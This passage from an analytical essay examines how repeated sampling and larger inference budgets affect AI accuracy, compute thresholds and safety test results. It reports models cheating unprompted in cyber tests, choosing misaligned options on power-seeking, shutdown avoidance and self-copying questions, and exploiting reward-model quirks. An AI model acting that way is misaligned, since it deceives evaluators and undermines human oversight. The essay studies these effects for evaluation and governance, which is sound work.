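Iyengar also found that wrong programs by stronger models pass the tests more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose the weak model wrote correct programs 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's pass rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct and 97% of the strong one's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes. But its mistakes are harder to catch, so a test suite that was good enough for one model may let through a larger share of the next model's mistakes.

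### Reward models and judges

When no program can check the answers, developers train a reward model to score them and select the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the selected answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. With many samples, the reward model's accuracy on these answers therefore matters more than its average accuracy. Answers that exploit a quirk in the scoring also tend to be among the highest-scoring.

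The results depend heavily on the subject. Iyengar examined a score that combines many reward models and judges, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% accuracy with 4 samples and 93% with 64 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Asking a single language model to accept or reject each answer did better on GPQA, at 46 to 49%. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine verifiers without labelled answers, also notes that a verifier's strength can vary between questions.

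A majority vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using nine judge calls per answer instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy with 64 samples by 4.8 percentage points.

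### Comparing answers in pairs

Judging which of two answers is better may be easier than scoring one on its own. In a knockout tournament, the system pairs the answers at random, a judge picks the better one from each pair, and the winners go into the next round. With 1,024 answers, this takes ten rounds and 1,023 comparisons, while comparing every answer with every other would take 523,776 comparisons.

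Suppose the judge picks the correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a share p of the answers entering a round is correct, the share after the round is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.8

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are correct, and the second covers mixed pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer. If 1% of the original answers are correct, the winner is correct 62% of the time with 1,024 answers and 97% of the time with 16,384. Accuracy has no fixed ceiling below 100%, because each round gives the judge another chance to remove wrong answers.

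This depends on the errors being independent. If the judge consistently picks one persuasive wrong answer over the correct one, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to enter the tournament and win. Iyengar's judges accepted or rejected single answers rather than comparing pairs, but the wrong answers that most of them accepted suggest that such cases are common in mathematics.

### Scoring partial answers

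Search can greatly reduce the sampling needed if the system can recognise a good partial answer. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct, so ten complete answers have about a 1% chance of including a correct one. If the system instead generates ten candidates for each step, and a perfect scorer picks a correct one whenever there is one, it solves the problem 99% of the time with roughly the same compute.

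However, if a single wrong step ruins the answer, a scorer that picks the right step 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of success over ten steps. A Go program can learn to score positions from millions of finished games, but there is no comparable record of which half-written legal arguments or research plans led to good results.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

The best-known demonstration of large-scale sampling on a commercial model dates from December 2024. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 performed on 100 non-public puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

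The token counts work out to about 56,000 per sample in both settings, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer reasoning. Taking about 170 times as many samples halved the share of unsolved puzzles. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, while a person would solve one for about $5.

The submitted answers improved, not just coverage, so the system must have had some way of choosing among its samples. ARC Prize speculated that it used a search guided by an evaluator model. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which may have raised both scores but doesn't explain the difference between them.

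OpenAI never released this system to customers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model with less inference compute available. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

The benchmark has since become easy for cheap models. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a model released in July 2026 scored 89.0% at two cents per puzzle. That is slightly better than the preview's best result, at less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the cost. Sampling let OpenAI see this level of performance early, which can matter for safety, but only someone willing to pay thousands of dollars per question could have used it then.

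### Parallel samples and agents since 2025

The released o3 scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the defining theme of work in 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single puzzle using feedback on how well it works. The worked examples in each puzzle make this possible by acting like a small set of unit tests. A program that fails to reproduce them is certainly wrong, but one that reproduces them may still have found the wrong rule.

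According to ARC Prize, the best refinement system at the end of 2025 was one that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for $30 per puzzle. The best commercial model without a refinement system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. The two use different underlying models, so the 16-point gap does not measure how much refinement adds.

The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares two systems from one model family on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more inference compute, scored 87.5% at a presumed price of about $44 per puzzle, roughly ninety times as much. The gain is close to the one for o3-preview. It is unclear from the scores how much of it came from parallel answers and how much from longer reasoning.

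By December 2026, small teams were getting high scores on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an openly available Qwen model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model that can use tools, called agents, independently write and test programs for the same puzzle in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

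Frieder's system resembles case B, in which a third party builds a sampling system around someone else's open-weight model. But Frieder also compressed the model, trained it further and used reinforcement learning for one submission. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices. The jump from 24% to 91% therefore reflects a year of better models and better training as well as parallel agents.

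Software engineering provides a cleaner measurement and a much smaller gain. Iyengar analysed 22 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent at each of 492 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of real software issues. A language model acting as verifier estimated the chance that each proposed fix was correct, and the system submitted only fixes above a chosen threshold. A single unfiltered attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. Filtering that attempt at a threshold of 50% lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the system had no other attempt to submit. With the best threshold for each number of attempts from one to sixteen, the average improvement over submitting a random attempt was only 3.6 percentage points.

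Using different agents has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same problems. Together, 175 submitted systems solved all but 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which is 95% coverage. But 67 of the problems were each solved by fewer than one system in twenty, so a vote among systems would not find the right fix for those. Iyengar calculated that mixing two models' answers on MATH would add 5 percentage points if the models failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

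### Where users can benefit from sampling

Gains from repeated sampling are easiest to use in formal mathematics, where a proof checker rejects almost all wrong answers. They are also usable in programming when the tests are thorough or the desired result is easy to measure, as when a program must run faster while producing the same output. Fixing a bug from a written description is harder because the system must first work out what a correct fix would do.

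Some security work is among the favourable cases, because a successful break-in shows that the attack works, so almost no wrong answers are accepted. An attacker can often practise on a private copy of the program, where failures have few consequences and nobody notices them. But attempts against a live system may raise an alarm, and a private copy may differ from the real target. An expert must still sort through suspected weaknesses that come without working attacks. Defenders who use sampling to write secure code are worse placed than attackers, because passing the tests does not show that a program has no weakness. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a hidden bug in such code can do far more harm than a correct program does good.

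For questions with short answers but no checker, as in much of mathematics and science, voting and judges recover part of the gain. They recover less when the model's most frequent or most persuasive mistakes outnumber its correct answers. Essays, legal advice and long-range plans have no agreed test of success, so generating a thousand drafts mostly gives the reader more to sort through. Testing a laboratory procedure takes materials and days of work, so someone who can test only five gains little from generating a thousand, unless a model can already identify the five most promising.

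## How many attempts change behaviour and safety test results

A model given repeated attempts can solve more problems, but it can also show behaviour that never appeared in testing. A system that picks one answer from many may behave differently from the underlying model. Models also tend to score higher on tests for dangerous abilities when they get more attempts or tokens. These effects can occur in models above or below a compute threshold.

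### Rare behaviour at large scale

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in a million. A test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing this. If the test finds no failures, it shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Ten million uses would produce about ten harmful answers, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The expected number is the same whether one person draws ten million answers or ten million people draw one each, although a provider can notice the single heavy user more easily.

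In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. Their method relies on some queries being more likely than others to produce the behaviour. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that query shows the behaviour.

The highest probability that any single query in a set will elicit the behaviour tends to rise as the set grows. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks roughly as a power of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it. For example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The negative base-10 logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases in the number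 of queries would reduce it to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked two versions of Claude and their base models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly instead of drawing samples. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time,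 compared with 34% for the main method.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions in any wording. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the larger set of queries would include one that produced such instructions more than half the time.

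Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary use, where no one is trying to cause harm. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, the average error was 14 points. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the test results contain no warning.

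Safeguards are also generally weaker against many attempts than against one, because a harmful answer can become likely over many queries even if no single query reliably produces one. The forecasts of this risk cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while companies process billions. They also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful answers change their queries when the first ones fail.

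### How selection changes the output

When a system generates many answers and shows the user only one, a rare harmful answer reaches the user only if the system selects it. The effect of extra samples therefore depends on the score. For a behaviour that appears in 10% of single answers, the selected answer shows it this often:

| Samples | Score always prefers the behaviour | Score unrelated to it | Score always ranks it last |
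|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | practically never |

Best-of-n sampling can make a behaviour at most n times as common as it is in single answers. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-million behaviour can appear in at most one in a thousand selected answers.

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the factor by which selection has changed each answer's probability and averages the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for best-of-n

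KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. For 10 samples, the bound is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. For 1,000 samples, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Converted back from logarithms, this means that selection makes the selected answers at most about 4 times as likely as before with 10 samples and about 370 times with 1,000, taking a geometric average.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an approximation. It is nearly exact when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, as with long texts, but can be far too high when there are few possible answers. If a model has only two answers and gives each half the time, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many samples the system draws.

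A small divergence does not guarantee safe behaviour. Raising the rate of a harmful behaviour from one in a million answers to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 to the divergence. A developer who sells a best-of-n system therefore needs to test the answers it selects, because tests of single answers from the model may miss this increase.

### Answers that exploit the score

Developers usually select answers with a reward model, whose scores only approximate what they want. The highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

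Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but gets the top score because of a quirk in the reward model. The system has a 1% chance of selecting such an answer with 10 samples, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The first few samples improve the result because the score helps the system avoid ordinary bad answers, but with many more samples it usually selects a useless one. Similarly, if a reward model overrates flattery, the system's behaviour will become more flattering as it chooses from more answers.

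Khalaf and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall in two experiments. In one, they assigned scores to 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The score equalled true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Quality eventually fell as the number of samples grew. When the mismatch between score and quality affected only the top 5% of answers, picking at random with better odds for high-scoring answers produced about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

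The other experiment followed the design of a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which one reward model stands in for true quality and smaller ones are trained to imitate it. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs where a quarter of the training labels were wrong, quality again rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. They call this pattern inevitable, but their theorem shows only that, under its assumptions, quality changes direction at most once, so it may also keep rising.

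Whether choosing among many answers improves accuracy depends heavily on the reward model that scores them. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) chose among 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, selecting with the smallest of four reward models gave accuracy 5.6% below that of a single answer. The other three reward models raised accuracy by 4 to 13%. They also tested a selection rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer. With the smallest reward model, this rule avoided the loss, but its gain over a single answer was under 1% and within the margin of error.

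A developer who looks only at the scores will not notice the decline. With n samples, the reward model scores the selected answer above a fresh single answer up to n/(n + 1) of the time, or 99.9% for 1,000 samples. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the average amount by which it overrates the selected answer grows without limit as the number of samples increases. True quality may still improve in that case, but the score becomes a worse guide to how much.

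### Selecting for safer answers

More sampling can also make a system safer, as the last column of the table above shows. If 10% of a model's answers are unsafe and the score always ranks unsafe answers last, a system with 10 samples returns an unsafe answer only when all 10 are unsafe.

Real safety checks make mistakes, which limit the benefit just as a faulty verifier limits accuracy. Suppose a check passes every safe answer and 5% of unsafe ones, and the system returns one of the answers that pass. The share of unsafe answers falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and drawing more samples won't reduce it further. If the unsafe answers that pass tend to get the highest scores, choosing the top-scoring answer can make the system less safe as it draws more samples.

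The benefit also depends on who controls the selection. A provider that runs the model can use a safety score to choose which answer the user sees. But a user who submits the same request many times sees every answer, and someone running an open-weight model can choose a score that favours harmful answers. Extra computation may also help in other ways. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it made models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

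### Cyber tests with larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how the inference budget changes the results of dangerous-capability tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests AISI ran with the security company Irregular, in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

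An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. A developer could afford that, but costs rise quickly with longer tasks and higher token limits.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended AISI's work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The cyber part included 71 tasks in which a model must break into a system or program and retrieve hidden text. Ten models made five attempts at each task and learned whether they had succeeded. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Five models also tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at that limit.

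Results in other subjects were mixed. Raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields. Going well beyond the usual budgets added almost nothing on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, or on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software problems. A low budget therefore doesn't always hide ability, and testers have to try several budgets to find out whether it does.

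AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the cyber results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

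The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's earlier post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation.

A low token limit reduces success most on longer tasks because they need more tokens. AISI studied its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found that the number of tokens needed to succeed rises almost in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and a one-hour task needs millions. With a fixed limit, the model may run out of tokens on the tasks that would show its most advanced abilities.

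AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress. It says that a constant limit makes models comparable over time, and that without one the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. A low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it can mislead someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a developer's danger threshold. Caparelli Piochi calls this problem evaluation staleness.

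### Longer attempts and more attempts

Most of these cyber results show the effect of longer attempts rather than repeated sampling. The curves average success across separate attempts, so the gains come from giving each attempt more tokens, not from making more attempts.

On their five non-cyber benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the coverage models achieved with one long attempt and with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, the gain was only about 3 percentage points. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget, though that test had only 12 problems. A user without a reliable way to check answers would gain less.

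The number of attempts still matters on long cyber tasks, where success varies from one attempt to the next. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed two simulated networks, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the true success rate on Cooling Tower is 30%, a test with one attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, and a test with five would miss it 17% of the time.

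Some tests combine a low token limit with several attempts. AISI gave models five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens each, and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The comparison is fair because every model had the same budget, but models that perform equally well at 2.5 million tokens may perform differently at 50 million.

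More attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI data on five models, which cheated unprompted in 8 to 14% of cyber test runs. A model that cheats in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of cheating at least once in five runs. A test that counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds therefore needs a check on how the model succeeded.

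For some tasks, a newer model makes much more difference than extra attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. The two GPT-6 models, with cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

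## How much training compute extra samples can replace

Most of the dispute over thresholds and sampling is about how many extra answers make up for a given reduction in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has used a tenth of the training compute set by the EU threshold. If thirty answers per question make up the difference, almost anyone could get the performance of a regulated model from one that the threshold misses. Researchers have estimated the number of extra answers needed from board games, published benchmark scores and direct comparisons of small and large models. Their estimates for a tenfold difference in training compute are fairly close, but they disagree much more about how large a difference extra answers can make up.

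### Training compute as a unit of measurement

Tools, prompts and sampling methods improve different benchmarks, so their gains in percentage points are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts these gains into training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50% on a test with some technique, and a developer would need 5×10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach that score without it. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is then 5.

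In a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school arithmetic problem, and a verifier trained for the purpose picked the one with the highest rating. This system beat a 175-billion-parameter version that gave one answer per problem. Both versions had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one had taken about 26 times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the sampling method was worth a more than 26-fold increase in training compute. Writing and rating the 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute as one answer from the small model, while one answer from the large model took about 26 times as much, so the sampling system used only about eight times as much inference compute as the large model.

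The figure of 26 is probably too high, because the definition compares models that use their training compute efficiently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, and developers now aim for about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with these proportions is compute-optimal, meaning that no other size would predict text better for the same training compute. The large GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, so a better-proportioned model could have matched it with less compute. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the training, because more training tends to help with all tasks, while most techniques help with only a few kinds.

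Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the improvement of early reasoning models on mathematics and science questions was equivalent to using about 10 times as much training compute, with a range from 1 to 100. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning suggests that training the model to reason and letting it write more contribute about equally. Because gains multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3. The longer answers used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

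### Estimates from board games and code

The earliest estimate of the trade-off between training and search comes from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero and varied the number of positions they searched before each move from 1 to 512. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. The trade-off ended when search reached its minimum of one position.

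Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference*, used existing results to estimate how far several techniques, including search in games and repeated sampling in programming, can replace training compute with inference compute. They set the limit where the marginal rate became worse than six to one, which they considered very inefficient. Their general rule is that a technique can save about one order of magnitude of training compute in return for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference compute.

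Villalobos and Atkinson's table, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces, gives two figures for repeated sampling. When answers are hard to check, increasing inference compute by 1.45 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 28, can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. When answers are easy to check, six orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace three of training compute. This is a worse rate, since each tenfold saving in training takes a hundredfold increase in inference, but sampling can replace much more training because a system with a reliable checker can keep sampling until it finds a rare correct answer. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to allow such easy checks, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

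The six-order figure means a million times the usual inference, which is 100 times the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues drew. Villalobos and Atkinson also acknowledge that the two rates vary a good deal between tasks.

### A small model against one fourteen times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model and 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution. They then sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best way to spend the inference budget at each level.

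Easy problems gained most from a series of revisions, since the first attempt was usually on the right track, while hard problems often did best with a mix of revisions and independent attempts. By choosing the mix to suit the difficulty, the researchers could match ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 samples instead of 256.

They then set the small model against one with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, which gave a single answer to each problem. Both sides had the same total compute for training and use. The small model could spend what it had saved in training on extra samples, and its share per question depended on how many questions the saving had to cover. If R is the number of tokens the large model generates over its lifetime, divided by the number of training tokens, then the small model can generate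 this many times as many tokens as the large one:

14 + 39/R

Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. At R = 0.16, where a model gets little use, the small model could generate about 260 times as many tokens. The multiple fell to 63 at R = 0.79 and to 16 at R = 22.

The small model generally did better on easy and intermediate questions when R was low, but kept its advantage only on the easy ones when R was high. It did worse on the hardest questions, which it almost never solved and where extra inference helped very little. Snell and colleagues conclude that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

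For a threshold, the small model's losses at high R matter less than its losses on hard questions. The test held total compute equal, but someone who wants a particular result may be willing to use more. On hard questions, though, if 260 times as much inference hardly helps, using somewhat more is unlikely to. The test also favoured the small model, because it gave the large model only one attempt and left out the compute used to measure question difficulty. That measurement took 2,048 attempts per question, about eight times the largest budget in the comparison.

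*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compares models much further apart in size. It reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using a sampling and search strategy chosen to suit it, outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. In its comparisons, small models used 100 to 1,000 times less total compute. The large model again answered without such a strategy, and the questions were math problems with short, definite answers.

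The purpose of the threshold determines whether a single attempt is a fair standard for the large model. If lawmakers worry about a fixed level of ability, the small model has reached that level even if the large model could also improve with more attempts. If they want to find the most capable models at any given time, the large model should get the same sampling budget, and the small one would then probably fall behind again.

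### Ord's model that gains three orders of magnitude

The best-known version of the argument goes much further than a factor of 14. In the essay of February 2025, Ord suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Suppose a model uses 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, the first large training run on text, and then 10,000 times the usual inference compute. If each order of magnitude of extra inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, the four extra orders add 2.8. The total is equivalent to 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6×10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, which rounds up to the 10²⁷ in Ord's example. The factor of 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. Nobody has measured the factor precisely, and the result is very sensitive to it. A factor of 0.5 would give 10²⁶ FLOP, and a factor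 of 1 would give 10²⁸.

The next table shows how much extra inference a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need under each estimate, assuming that the rate stays constant within its range:

| Estimate | To match 10²⁵ | To match 10²⁶ | To match 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule | 27 times | 720 times | 19,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, expensive checks | 28 times | out of range | out of range |
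| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checks | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

All three estimates imply that a hundred samples could close the gap to the EU threshold. They differ about the gap to the leading models, which were trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson support a trade large enough to close that gap only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and then only with a hundred times the inference in Ord's example. The argument is therefore much stronger for models just below a threshold than for the idea that a small model could rival the best ones.

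The main difficulty, which Ord concedes, is that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of inference can exceed. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Ord replies that companies are quickly finding ways to use more, and cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But the two models were trained differently, and the o3 preview's own compute rose only about 170-fold between its two settings, so the result doesn't show that one model can make use of a 10,000-fold increase.

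In the abstract of the February essay, Ord warned that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training compute. In the October version, Ord writes only that it could "potentially undermine" such measures. Ord also drops the formula and now says ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, with gains that often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The example of the 10²⁴ model is unchanged, but Ord adds that thresholds need not be abandoned, partly because models with a lot of training can benefit from extra inference too.

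### Scores of released models

In an analysis published in August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. The work came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the results by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

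On four benchmarks, models with more training generally scored higher at any given number of tokens. In every half-year of releases, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened or fell. On most of the benchmarks, newer models reached their best scores at higher numbers of tokens, but Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent change in how quickly scores rose before that point.

The plateau in these data is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point is a separate model or setting. The flattening shows that the models that wrote the most were not the best ones, but not how any one of them would do with a larger budget. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for individual models, the curves flattened on some benchmarks and kept rising on others.

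To estimate how much inference can replace training, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute needed to score 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.2 orders. On these figures, replacing training compute takes slightly less extra inference than Ruiloba Portilla reports.

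Even the corrected rate is rough. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the gap between a model in one group and a model in the other could be anywhere from half to one and a half orders of magnitude. Most companies don't publish their training compute, and estimates of it have wide margins of error. The data were also too sparse to compare models by training compute, token count and release date together, so some of the apparent benefit of more training may come from better methods in newer models.

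The analysis also needs a correction because it counts tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If both groups consisted of compute-optimal models, those trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have about a third as many parameters. Generating fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Actual models often have different proportions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that ratio, the smaller model would need about ten times as much inference compute to generate fourteen times as many tokens.

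More importantly for the third premise, these token counts come mostly from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla says the analysis does not capture repeated sampling and filtering, and recommends studying them further. A rate measured on single long answers may not hold for a thousand short ones.

### Why more training makes samples go further

Ruiloba Portilla also compared the two gpt-oss models at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. These results suggest that inference substitutes less well for training on harder tasks, because a smaller model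 that gains less from each extra token falls further behind as the token budget grows. Ruiloba Portilla, however, concludes at one point that inference substitutes best on harder tasks.

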